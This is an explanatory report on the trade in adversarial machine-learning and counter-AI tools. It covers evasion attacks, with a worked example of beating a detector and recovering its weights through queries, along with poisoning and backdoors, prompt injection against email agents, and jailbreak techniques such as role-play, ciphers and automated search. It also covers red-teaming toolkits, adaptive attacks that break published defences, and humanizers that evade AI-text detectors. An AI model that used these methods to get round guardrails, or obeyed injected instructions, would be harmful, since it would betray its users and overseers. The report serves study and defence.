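# Markets for adversarial machine-learning tools and counter-AI software, and the control of dual-use attack code

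## What adversarial machine learning and counter-AI software are

Adversarial machine learning is the study and practice of deliberately making machine-learning systems fail, and of defending them against such attacks. Its methods can let a spammer slip mail past a filter, a user get a chatbot to give advice that its maker has forbidden, or a competitor copy a company's model from the outside. Counter-AI software is a narrower and more commercial category, covering software or goods meant to defeat, deceive or degrade someone else's AI system. Researchers give such tools away, security firms sell them to companies that want to test their own systems, armed forces pay for their development, and criminals rent them out.

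*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The March 2025 edition is still current. It limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, so stealing a model by guessing an administrator's password counts as an ordinary cyberattack.

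### Classifiers and language models

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. It represents each input as a list of numbers, called features, and computes a score from them. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Developers find the weights by training, in which an algorithm runs through labelled examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Neural networks stack many layers of such arithmetic, but they still produce a score and have a boundary between one answer and the other.

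Given a passage of text, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, adds one of them to the passage, and repeats. Developers first train the model on vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and then train it further on human examples and ratings to steer it away from harmful answers. This further training and any filters around the model make up its guardrails. A company that builds a product on the model usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types. Many products also feed the model web pages or documents, and some let it act through tools such as an email account, which makes it an agent.

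OODA Loop's *The Challenges of and Defending Against Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) sorts attacks by whether they make a system learn, do or reveal the wrong thing. Guardrails have since given attackers another aim, which is to get round the owner's restrictions on how a system is used. Vassilev and colleagues call this misuse enablement.

### Evasion, with a worked example

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, often so slightly that a person would not notice, to make a trained model misjudge it. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

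Finding one is an optimisation problem. Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, f for the model, L for the loss and δ for the change. The attacker looks for the δ that makes

L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker changes the input to increase the model's error as much as possible while keeping the size of the change within a budget, ε. The budget might cap the change to any single feature, the overall distance between the original and changed inputs, or the number of features that change.

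A toy detector might score a file by multiplying its three features by the weights (2, −1, 3) and adding the results, then flag any file that scores above 0. A malicious file with the features (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) scores 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the detector flags it. If an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.15, they can lower the score most by decreasing the first and third features, which have positive weights, and increasing the second, which has a negative weight. These changes lower the score by 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.9. The altered file, (0.25, 0.75, 0.05), scores −0.1, so the detector does not flag it.

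Large inputs are especially vulnerable because the small pushes add up. A detector with 10,000 features, and weights of the same average size, would lose the same 0.8 to a push of only 0.00004 on each feature, and a photograph has far more than 10,000 pixels. Neural networks are not linear, but an attacker who has the model can compute the direction in which its loss grows fastest and move the input that way. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, one of the standard techniques, takes a single such step, and on the toy detector it gives the calculation above. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and brings the result back within the budget after each one.

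All this assumes that the attacker knows the weights, which is called white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. If the toy detector returns its score, the attacker can still work out the weights with four queries. The attacker submits the file once, then three more times, each time raising a different one of its three features by 0.1. The score changes by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and dividing each change by 0.1 gives the weights. Real classifiers take more work, though recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

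*Safeguarding AI*, Fatima's primer for policymakers, treats black-box attacks as the ones that matter because outsiders rarely get full access to a commercial model. That is true of closed models, but limited access protects them less than it seems to, because an attack that works on one model often works on another and an attacker can practise on a substitute. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, and Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can use such models to prepare attacks on closed ones.

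Evasion attacks can also be physical. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and put black and white stickers on road signs that a sign classifier then misread. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard policy paper that introduced many officials to the subject, imagined a terrorist who paralyses a city's traffic with $1.50 worth of tape. This scenario extrapolates from the sticker experiments, since a physical attack has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light, and a car has more information than the output of one classifier.

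The attackers whom investigators have caught tend to use cruder methods, so anyone selling sophisticated evasion code is competing with those methods. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than solved an optimisation problem. Federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man used wigs to help get fake driving licences past the identity service ID.me.

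### Poisoning, extraction, prompt injection and jailbreaks

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker who controls some of the training data adds or alters examples so that the finished model makes errors that benefit the attacker. Crude poisoning lowers the whole model's accuracy, which routine checks tend to catch. A backdoor is harder to spot. In 2017 researchers put a small patch on some training images and gave those images a false label. The classifier learned to associate the patch with the label, so it misclassified any later image with the patch.

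Large models learn from data that nobody controls as a whole, which gives attackers a chance to poison it. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the domains and change what they serve. Poisoning still requires some influence over someone else's training process. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involve systems that kept learning from public input: Gmail's spam filter, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew within a day in 2016.

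Model extraction uses a system's responses to queries to reconstruct the model itself, as the four queries to the toy detector did on a small scale. Attackers generally can't copy a large neural network exactly, so they aim for a substitute that performs about as well. Sometimes they want the substitute to avoid paying for the original, but often they want it because they can plan white-box attacks on a good copy. Related attacks try to extract information about the training data, such as whether it included a given patient's record.

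Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as text. Suppose an assistant reads a user's mailbox, and an attacker sends an email that contains an instruction to forward certain messages to an outside address. The model may comply because it can't reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from a stranger's. The victim is usually the user. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for instructions that users type themselves. From here on, "prompt injection" means only instructions hidden in material that the model reads. The potential harm is greater with agents, since a hijacked agent can run code or send data out.

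A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its guardrails, and the attacker is the user. People find jailbreaks both by hand and with automated methods. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for example through role-play. Others put a request in a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training did not cover, such as a rare language or a cipher. Automated methods search for strings of text that make a compliant answer more likely, or use one model to write attempts and another to judge the results. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can instead retrain it until it no longer refuses.

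These weaknesses are often harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop of specialists from industry, government and universities. It notes that a programmer can usually patch a faulty line of code, but fixing a model may require expensive retraining that makes it perform somewhat worse on non-adversarial inputs, and sometimes no fix is feasible. Developers may therefore leave systems with known weaknesses online. But companies that constantly retrain their models can also remove a weakness by accident. An attack tool may thus work for years or stop working next week, and its seller may not know which.

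### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

Adversarial machine learning and counter-AI software concern attacks on AI systems, such as altering a phishing page so that a machine-learning filter lets it through. Market reports often lump these together with attacks that use AI against people, such as writing phishing emails with a chatbot.

Someone asked a US defence information centre about industry investment in "counter-artificial intelligence offensive tools and techniques", which can mean either offensive tools against AI or ways to counter offensive AI. The centre's response, *Counter-AI Offensive Tools and Techniques* (Payne, Friar and Smedley, 2024), mostly covers the second meaning. It mentions attacks on AI, but the products it names, such as IBM's QRadar Advisor, use AI to protect networks. It also cites a forecast that spending on AI for cybersecurity would reach $46 billion by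 2027, but that figure is not evidence about the trade in tools that attack AI.

Enterprise AI World's *Adversarial AI Cybersecurity Implications* also puts both activities under one label. Its most striking figure is that up to 60 per cent of recipients open the email in phishing campaigns where criminals use AI to deceive people.

The categories overlap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2021 that the most sophisticated attackers might use machine learning to defeat machine-learning defences. A criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot to write malware also attacks an AI system and then uses it to attack others. Even a strict definition leaves some cases unclear. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* uses the classic triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which fits a jailbreak poorly because nobody has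 stolen anything or broken the service, and the user has got exactly what they asked for.

### What "counter-AI" means

Counter-AI is a term from defence and intelligence circles, and in American legislation it refers to attacks on AI. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Act* (2024) in May of that year. Senator Warner's office (2024) said the bill would set up a centre at the National Security Agency to write guidance to "prevent or mitigate counter-AI techniques", which implies that the techniques are attacks. Congress later enacted the idea in the defence act for fiscal 2025, as AGORA's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* entry records. The following year's act, as summarised in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), calls for guidance from the agency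 against theft or sabotage by nation states.

Other writers use "counter-AI" more broadly. In The Cipher Brief's *Counter-AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, a former CIA official calls for a counter-AI strategy with both defensive and offensive parts, so hardening one's own models also counts. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, includes methods that exploit an opponent's dependence on data, which may not involve attack code. The narrower sense, tools against someone else's AI, is more useful for discussing a market because it describes something people can buy. It also covers civilian goods that their makers would not describe in military terms, such as clothing that confuses cameras.

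### What changes hands

The goods come in several forms, which differ mainly in how much skill the buyer needs. Published knowledge requires the most skill and costs the least. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 references to the field on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Free toolkits package well-known attacks as code, so a programmer can run them against a chosen model without working through the mathematics. Prompts require even less skill, since anyone can paste text into a chatbot.

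Modified models are open-weight models that somebody has altered, often to remove refusals. Downloading one is risky because it may contain a backdoor, which can survive further training. With a service, the seller runs the attack or hosts the model, so the customer needs only money. Services range from professional red teaming, in which a system's owner pays for an attack on it, to illicit chatbots. Account access means a login to a commercial model, perhaps stolen or shared. It helps a buyer carry out an attack rather than being one itself, since jailbreaks and black-box attacks on commercial models need queries, and using somebody else's account hides who is sending them. Physical objects can also carry a computed attack, such as the pattern on adversarial eyeglass frames, and the wearer need not know that the pattern came from solving an optimisation problem.

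Most of these goods are dual-use, meaning that testers and attackers can use the same item. Defenders also need attacks to build some defences. In adversarial training, one of the most promising defences against evasion, the defender generates adversarial examples and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. Testing a defence requires attack code too. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that looked strong against old attacks but failed against new ones, and one team got round 13 of them by designing an attack for each.

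Motives also vary among people who intend to make a system fail. Artists use free poisoning tools to protect their work from companies that would train on it, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that malicious users could do harm with the same tools. Comiter compared some attacks on AI with privacy tools such as Tor, because people under autocratic governments might use the attacks to escape surveillance. Musser and colleagues doubted that anyone could clearly define "attack", and gave the example of a person who wears sunglasses to make face recognition harder. Stolen accounts are the clearest exception to dual use, since a tester with the owner's permission does not need them.

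## Open-source attack toolkits and the trade in AI security testing

Most legally available attack code is free. Universities and technology companies publish it on GitHub, the main hosting site for open-source software, and anyone can download it without giving a name or a reason. Testing firms build on this free code and make most of their money from monitoring, reports and expert labour.

### How the toolkits work

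The earliest toolkits were libraries for researchers. CleverHans dates from 2016, Foolbox and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) from 2017, and TextAttack from 2019. The user writes a short program that supplies a trained model, some labelled inputs, a choice of attack and a limit on the size of the change. The library calculates the changes and returns the altered inputs, which the user can then use to measure how far the model's accuracy falls. Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so TextAttack swaps words or characters instead.

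*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a standard interface to models built with TensorFlow, PyTorch and several other machine-learning libraries, so the same attack code works on all of them. The user still has to know how to program and, for the strongest attacks, have a copy of the model.

Microsoft's Counterfit (2021) was made for security staff rather than researchers, and let users run existing attacks by typing commands. It was the company's main tool only briefly. Microsoft (2024) said that Counterfit was still useful for traditional systems but did not meet its needs for generative AI. One difficulty is that testers need a way to decide whether a chatbot's free text counts as a failure, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong.

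The toolkit garak tests language models by pairing "probes", which send prompts designed to provoke a particular failure, with "detectors", which check the responses for it. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *garak* that they modelled the design on Nmap, a program that security teams already used to scan networks, because many of those teams had little experience with AI. The chip company NVIDIA now maintains garak. Users need no knowledge of machine learning. They enter the model's name and, for a commercial model, an access key. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the tool has more than 190 probes and by default collects five responses to each prompt, since a model's answers vary. It reports a failure rate for each probe and provides a log of the attempts that worked, which is as useful to an attacker as to the model's owner.

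Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) introduced PyRIT, Microsoft's replacement for Counterfit. It can run fixed scans or hold a whole conversation with the target, adapting each message to the last response. Microsoft's *PyRIT* now includes a browser-based graphical interface, and Microsoft tells newcomers on the project's page that they need not be experienced red teamers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) credits PyRIT with moving Microsoft's testers from fully manual probing to work supported by automation, but also acknowledges that a more powerful tool can do more harm as well as more good.

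The newest tools also automate the planning of attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents an agent from the testing firm Dreadnode. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent assembles the attacks, runs them and writes the report. The time saving given in the paper's subtitle, "from weeks to hours", is the vendor's claim about its own product.

People still have to judge what to test and what the results mean. According to *PyRIT*, Rubinlake's profile of the tool, human experts must interpret its output and decide which fixes come first. Attackers probably need less of this judgement, because one prompt that works may be enough for them, while a tester has to estimate how often a failure occurs and whether it matters.

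### Who maintains the tools and who uses them

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 toolkits on GitHub. Twenty-two came from universities, five from companies and one from an individual. Evasion made up 89 per cent of the attacks they offered. Only five had received any change to their main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026, and of those five, only ART was well known. The median toolkit became inactive after about 3.4 years.

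This decline is roughly what one would expect of software that researchers write for a paper and have no funding to maintain. ART has had steadier backing, since IBM contributed it to a Linux Foundation body in 2020. As Owotogbe and colleagues point out, code that is no longer updated may still be usable, and an attack on an old classifier doesn't stop working just because nobody has edited the file. Their sample also leaves out garak and PyRIT, so the decline it records is mainly in tools for attacking classifiers.

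The table gives GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks. Owotogbe and colleagues collected the figures for the first five tools in January 2026. The garak figure is from Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak* in November 2026, and the PyRIT figure is from Rubinlake's profile that autumn.

| Tool | Began | Home | Stars | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 2016 | Academic | 6,402 | Last change in 2023 |
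| Foolbox | 2017 | Academic | 2,936 | Last change in 2024 |
| ART | 2017 | IBM, then Linux Foundation | 5,784 | Active in January 2026 |
| TextAttack | 2019 | Academic | 3,348 | Last change in 2025 |
| Counterfit | 2021 | Microsoft | 904 | Last change in 2025 |
| garak | 2023 | NVIDIA | about 10,000 | 45 accepted contributions in two months |
| PyRIT | 2024 | Microsoft | about 4,500 | Two major updates since July 2026 |

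Interest has moved to language models. CleverHans gained 972 GitHub stars in 2019 and 221 in 2025. In the 61 days to 16 November 2026, garak, which tests language models, gained 769, nearly as many as ART gained in all of 2025.

Download figures are available for two of the tools. Pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page shows 1.9 million downloads of ART since its release, including 27,716 in the latest 30 days covered. Rubinlake's profile lists about 80,000 downloads of PyRIT in the 30 days to 30 September 2026. Neither figure measures how many people use the tool. Many companies have systems that reinstall every package each time they test their own software, and the ART figure includes those downloads. Mirrors, servers that automatically copy each new release, can also inflate a count, although PyPI Stats excludes them from its cumulative totals.

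These figures are almost worthless as a sign of misuse. A bank's test server might download ART a thousand times in a month, whereas a criminal needs only one copy and can get it from a friend. Stars are no better, because few criminals would bookmark an attack tool in public. Owotogbe and colleagues decline to treat stars even as evidence of industrial use. The figures do show that the tools are easy to find and that many people, or their machines, download them.

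### Why defenders need working attacks

A defence is only as good as its performance against the most successful attack that someone might try. Testers can try only some attacks, so the highest success rate they find is a minimum, and the true figure may be far higher. Testing with weak attacks therefore makes a defence look stronger than it is. Researchers found this repeatedly with image classifiers and have now found it with language models.

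Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The original tests generally used either a fixed list of old attack prompts or a general-purpose search method with a small computing budget. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which they adjusted to each defence. Each attack ran in a loop that generated inputs, scored the target's responses and kept promising inputs for the next round. Some versions used gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do, and others used a second language model to suggest changes. The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

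The adaptive attacks broke all 12 defences, with success rates above 90 per cent for most. Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on its user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. The human contestants found 265 successful attacks on the marking defence and 178 on the repetition defence.

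Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and chose whichever method seemed most likely to work against each defence, so their results don't measure how hard the defences are to beat. A filter that a well-equipped research team can defeat might still stop a casual attacker. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence isn't secure if a day of ordinary computing can defeat it. That standard seems right for a system that guards something valuable, but too strict for one that mainly has to discourage casual abuse. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a separate study with similar results, in which adaptive attacks beat all eight prompt-injection defences tested.

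The retest also matters for the toolkits, because a scan with fixed, public probes is much the same kind of test that misled the researchers who built the original defences, and a developer can train a model to pass it. NVIDIA now includes some adaptive probes in garak, which should help. But automated attacks on language models remain clumsy. One well-known method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of only 20 word fragments, and Nasr and colleagues say that skilled people routinely do better than such methods. Against image classifiers, by contrast, simple algorithms beat any human. For now, a company that wants to know whether its chatbot is secure has a reason to pay for human testers as well as software.

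All of this is an argument for defenders to have good attack code. It does not settle whether everyone else should have it too.

### What testing firms sell

Since the basic tools are free, firms charge for what they add to them. Promptfoo, for example, gives away a library for writing test cases for language-model applications and running attacks against them, and sells a version for large companies. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the firm and build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for business agents. OpenAI stressed automated red teaming, but also records of what a company tested and when, which help the company satisfy auditors and regulators. It said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies "trust" Promptfoo's tools, which could mean anything from having a contract to having one engineer who uses the free version. OpenAI also promised to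 keep developing the open-source project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the parties did not disclose the terms.

Free code also supports other businesses. NVIDIA's *garak* site says that many companies have built successful products on the tool, though the site's opening lines name none.

Large security companies have bought many of the specialists. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists these deals, among others:

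| Buyer | Firm | Price | What the buyer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | A base for its AI security product |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | about $500 million (estimate) | Checks on AI models |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Control over how companies use AI |
| Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million | Guardrails for models and agents in use |
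| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Detection of and response to attacks on AI |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about $250 million | Monitoring of staff use of AI |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Defences for models in use |
| Tenable | Apex Security | about $105 million | – |

The eight prices total roughly $2.6 billion, but five are approximate. They are a poor measure of the value of attack code, because most of the buyers wanted products that watch or filter AI systems in daily use.

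In November 2026, CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Dreadnode, which attacks its customers' AI agents to find their weaknesses, and Fiddler AI, whose platform tests agents before launch and blocks harmful inputs and outputs while they run. TecStudio's *CrowdStrike compra duas startups de segurança em IA* (2026) gives the prices as $95 million for Dreadnode and $400 million for Fiddler. CBINEWS's *CrowdStrike收购两家AI安全初创，据报耗资4.95亿美元* (2026) traces the total to a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, and says that Dreadnode advertises more than 100 attack techniques and ranks the flaws it finds by severity. If the reported split is right, the price for Dreadnode, which specialises in attacks, was less than a quarter of the price for Fiddler, which also protects agents while they run. That fits a market in which anyone can download the attacks. However, two firms are a small sample, and they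 may have differed in revenue and size.

The trade is still a small part of the security industry. SecurityWeek counted 426 security mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before.

### Bounties and brokers

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who finds a flaw and reports it privately, so that the maker can fix it. Some AI developers pay bounties for jailbreaks. The most visible contest to include AI products is Pwn2Own, run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers who demonstrate working attacks on widely used software.

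Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* reports that contestants at the May 2026 event tried ten of the 13 AI targets on offer. Five teams attacked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, four attacked Anthropic's Claude Code, and two attacked Cursor, both with full success. Trend Micro attributed the coding agents' weaknesses to developer tools with too much power and to agents that ask users to accept risks they may not be able to judge. Other teams attacked the software that runs models or stores their data. A flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, would have given an attacker access to that machine.

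Contestants earned a little under $1.3 million in total across all categories, with the biggest prizes going to attacks on operating systems, browsers and the software that runs virtual machines. Within AI, the best-paid targets were NVIDIA's software and the programs that serve models. Much of the AI prize money therefore went to flaws in the ordinary code around a model, and many of the attacks would count as conventional hacking under the narrow NIST definition.

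Exploit brokers buy security flaws to resell, typically to governments, and the product's maker may never learn of them. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek says brokers pay up to $9 million for a chain of flaws that takes over a modern smartphone without any action by its owner, and up to $3 million for an attack on the Chrome or Safari browser. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells automated flaw-finding and so benefits if people believe flaws are valuable.

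There is no good public evidence that brokers buy flaws in AI models. This is only weak evidence that they don't, since brokers do much of their business in private, and they could well treat a flaw in model-serving software like any other software flaw. But there are reasons to expect little demand for jailbreaks at the prices brokers pay. A phone exploit can give a spy agency a target's messages, whereas a jailbreak usually gives the buyer only an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. A jailbreak can also stop working quickly, because the owner of a commercial chatbot can change the model for every user at once. Trend Micro notes that even with Ollama, a contestant may spend weeks on an attack only to find that it fails on the latest version.

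Jailbreaks come up on criminal forums. ZeroFox, a threat-intelligence firm, reported that in June 2026 a Russian-language user claimed to have got past the system prompt of Anthropic's Fable 5 one day after its public release. On another forum, someone asked whether anyone had tested a jailbreak on the new models. There is no record of a sale in either case.

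## Products that defeat AI detectors, cameras and identity checks

Software that makes AI detectors fail is sold openly to the public, whereas jailbreaks may have no open market. The best-known products are humanizers, which rewrite AI-generated text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Other products target cameras, image generators and the checks that banks run before opening an account. Researchers have tested humanizers repeatedly, with sharply conflicting results.

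### Who buys humanizers and how they work

*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. Sellers advertise mostly to students, but also to marketers who publish AI-written blog posts in bulk and don't want search engines to notice. Some humanizers are free and others cost around $20 a month, according to NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI*. Turnitin, whose software universities use to check student work, tracks roughly 150 humanizers. By July 2026, large technology companies and small start-ups were using social media to promote tools that trick teachers and detectors, according to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026).

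Some students told NBC News that they had written their work without AI but used a humanizer because they feared being falsely accused of cheating.

Like the toy file detector, a text detector flags whatever scores above a threshold. Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable the wording is, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Others are neural networks trained on examples of both. Either kind can flag a human's work, which is a false positive, or miss AI text.

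A humanizer carries out an evasion attack by rewriting text to move the detector's score to the human side of the threshold. There is no numerical limit on how much it can change the text, but it must preserve the meaning. Simple humanizers swap words for synonyms. Others are language models that the seller has instructed to write like a person or trained further for the purpose. Masrour and colleagues used well-known jailbreaks to make two humanizers reveal their instructions, including one to use "a conversational tone". Some of these products therefore add little more than instructions to a general-purpose model.

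The rewriting usually makes the text worse. Masrour and colleagues sorted the tools into three tiers by quality, then used GPT-4o to compare the fluency of each original text and its rewrite. GPT-4o picked the rewrite as more fluent 26 per cent of the time for the best tier and under 3 per cent for the worst. Some tools in the worst tier added invented citations or strings of question marks.

### Do humanizers work?

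*DAMAGE* is by three employees of Pangram Labs, which sells a detector. They had a commercial interest in their finding that humanizers beat rival detectors but that Pangram's own could cope. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human essays. GPTZero, a commercial rival, caught 99.7 per cent of plain AI essays but only 60 per cent of humanized ones. The detection rate of Binoculars, an academic detector based on predictability, fell from 94 to 28 per cent. Pangram's new model, which had trained on a small amount of humanized text, still caught 98 per cent of humanized essays.

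Training on humanized text explains less of that result than it seems to. A similar Pangram model that had seen no humanized text caught 96 per cent under the same conditions. The gap was much wider at the default threshold, where the new model caught 97 per cent and the other 73 per cent. But the new model also wrongly flagged 3.4 per cent of human essays, compared with 0.27 per cent for the other. A university checking 10,000 human-written essays would get about 340 false alarms instead of 27.

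A more independent test of the same company's detector came from two University of Chicago economists who declared no conflict of interest. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) took 1,992 human passages, including news articles, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. They then ran every AI passage through one humanizer, StealthGPT, at its default settings. Across the combinations of genre and model, Pangram missed at most 5 per cent of these passages, Originality.ai between 2 and 21 per cent, and GPTZero between 26 and 77 per cent.

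A year later, a team at Notre Dame got nearly the opposite result for Pangram. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash produce three versions of each of 642 published abstracts, two by rewriting the abstract and one by writing a new abstract from the article. After the humanizer Undetectable AI had processed these versions, Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96 per cent of them. The rewritten abstracts were harder to detect even before this processing, but that doesn't explain the whole result. Even if every abstract detected was one that Gemini had written from scratch, each detector still missed at least about 88 per cent of those.

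| Test | How the AI text changed | Detector | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues | Several humanizers | GPTZero | 0.3% | 40% |
| Masrour and colleagues | Several humanizers | Pangram's new model | 0% | 2% |
| Jabarian and Imas | StealthGPT | GPTZero | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| Jabarian and Imas | StealthGPT | Pangram | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Karr and colleagues | Undetectable AI | GPTZero | 38–44% | 96% |
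| Karr and colleagues | Undetectable AI | Pangram | 14–19% | 97–98% |

The choice of humanizer may explain much of the difference. Masrour and colleagues trained their new model only on output from the best tier of humanizers, which included StealthGPT. They left out the worst tier, which included Undetectable AI, because adding the weaker tools raised the false-positive rate. If Pangram's commercial detector was trained the same way, its training data included output from the humanizer that Jabarian and Imas tested but not from the one that Karr and colleagues tested. This is an inference, since both the detector and the humanizers changed between the tests.

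The most pessimistic findings on detectors came from an experiment that used no humanizer. A University of Florida team had language models imitate about 6,000 papers submitted to leading security conferences before ChatGPT existed. The team's *Watching the detectors* (2026) reports that the five most popular commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 0.05 and 68.6 per cent of the human papers and missed between 0.3 and 99.6 per cent of the imitations. Two of the five performed well, but their reliability fell dramatically when the team slightly changed the vocabulary it asked the models to use.

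Jabarian and Imas concluded that at least one detector was good enough to base policy on, while Patrick Traynor, who co-wrote the Florida paper, said that nobody should use detectors to decide such cases. The Chicago economists ran finished text in everyday genres through one commercial humanizer, whereas the Florida team changed how the model wrote in the first place and tested only technical papers. A detector company can subscribe to a humanizer and train on its output, but it can't train on the results of every instruction that a user might give a chatbot.

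Tests by the research group Epoch AI support this reading. It ran the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on text from three newer models. The detectors caught almost all the text written from a basic prompt. When the models were given five passages by a real author and told to imitate the style, the detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent of the imitations, and 24 to 29 per cent in scientific writing. Pangram missed nearly half of Gemini's scientific imitations. A careful user of an ordinary chatbot may therefore get part of what a humanizer offers without buying one, especially for academic prose.

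### What humanizers do to the facts

A rewrite that passes a detector may still be wrong. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) used a program to check whether 11 commercial humanizers had kept the numbers, dates, names and passages in quotation marks when they rewrote AI-written texts that October. Each tool had changed or dropped at least one of these in 35 to 65 per cent of the documents that contained any. Many of the altered quotations were sample phrases rather than anyone's words, so rewording them need not have made the text false. But 10 of the 11 tools also changed or dropped a number or name in at least a fifth of the documents.

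There were only 20 such documents for each tool, so the ranking of individual products is shaky. WriteHuman got the best evasion score, with seven commercial detectors giving its output an average 96 per cent probability of being human-written. It also changed 13 of 56 numbers and 8 of 23 names, so a student who pays for it may avoid an accusation of using AI but be questioned about incorrect figures.

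Detectors gave Undetectable AI's output an average probability of only 13 per cent of being human-written, although its output had defeated both detectors in the Notre Dame experiment. Detector companies may have caught up with it between the two studies, but the studies also used different source texts and mostly different detectors. Either way, the buyer of a humanizer has no good way to know whether it will work on the detector a particular teacher uses next month.

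Free software competes with these products. Wang and colleagues tested an open, downloadable humanizer on text from US federal agencies. It kept at least 97 per cent of the numbers and names, and four established detectors caught only 5 to 20 per cent of its rewrites at thresholds that allowed 5 per cent false positives. Jev, a general-purpose decision model not built to detect AI text, caught 57 per cent at the same false-positive rate, but at an ordinary threshold it misclassified 24 per cent of the human originals as AI.

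### How detector companies and universities respond

Turnitin launched AI detection in 2023, then countered evasion by adding a check for AI paraphrasing in July 2024 and "AI bypasser detection" for humanized text in August 2025, according to Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025). Turnitin argues that easy access to humanizers moves students from using AI to actively hiding it, according to Campus Technology's *New Turnitin Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025).

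Turnitin's other approach, from May 2025, is a controlled writing environment called Clarity. This seems more promising because a humanizer can change the wording of a finished essay but doesn't supply a history of how the student wrote it. Karr and colleagues likewise recommend that universities look at drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation. Chopra (2026) reported in October, in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*, that some universities have given up on detectors altogether.

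False positives are a large part of the reason. In the Notre Dame experiment, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of abstracts that Gemini had merely reworked, but under 4 per cent of the humanized ones. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing now carries more risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. Their comparison is somewhat unfair to the detector, because the prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human. That goes well beyond correcting grammar, and many universities would not count it as honest editing. Still, students who used AI only to polish a draft have a reason to buy a humanizer, as do those who used no AI but don't trust the detector.

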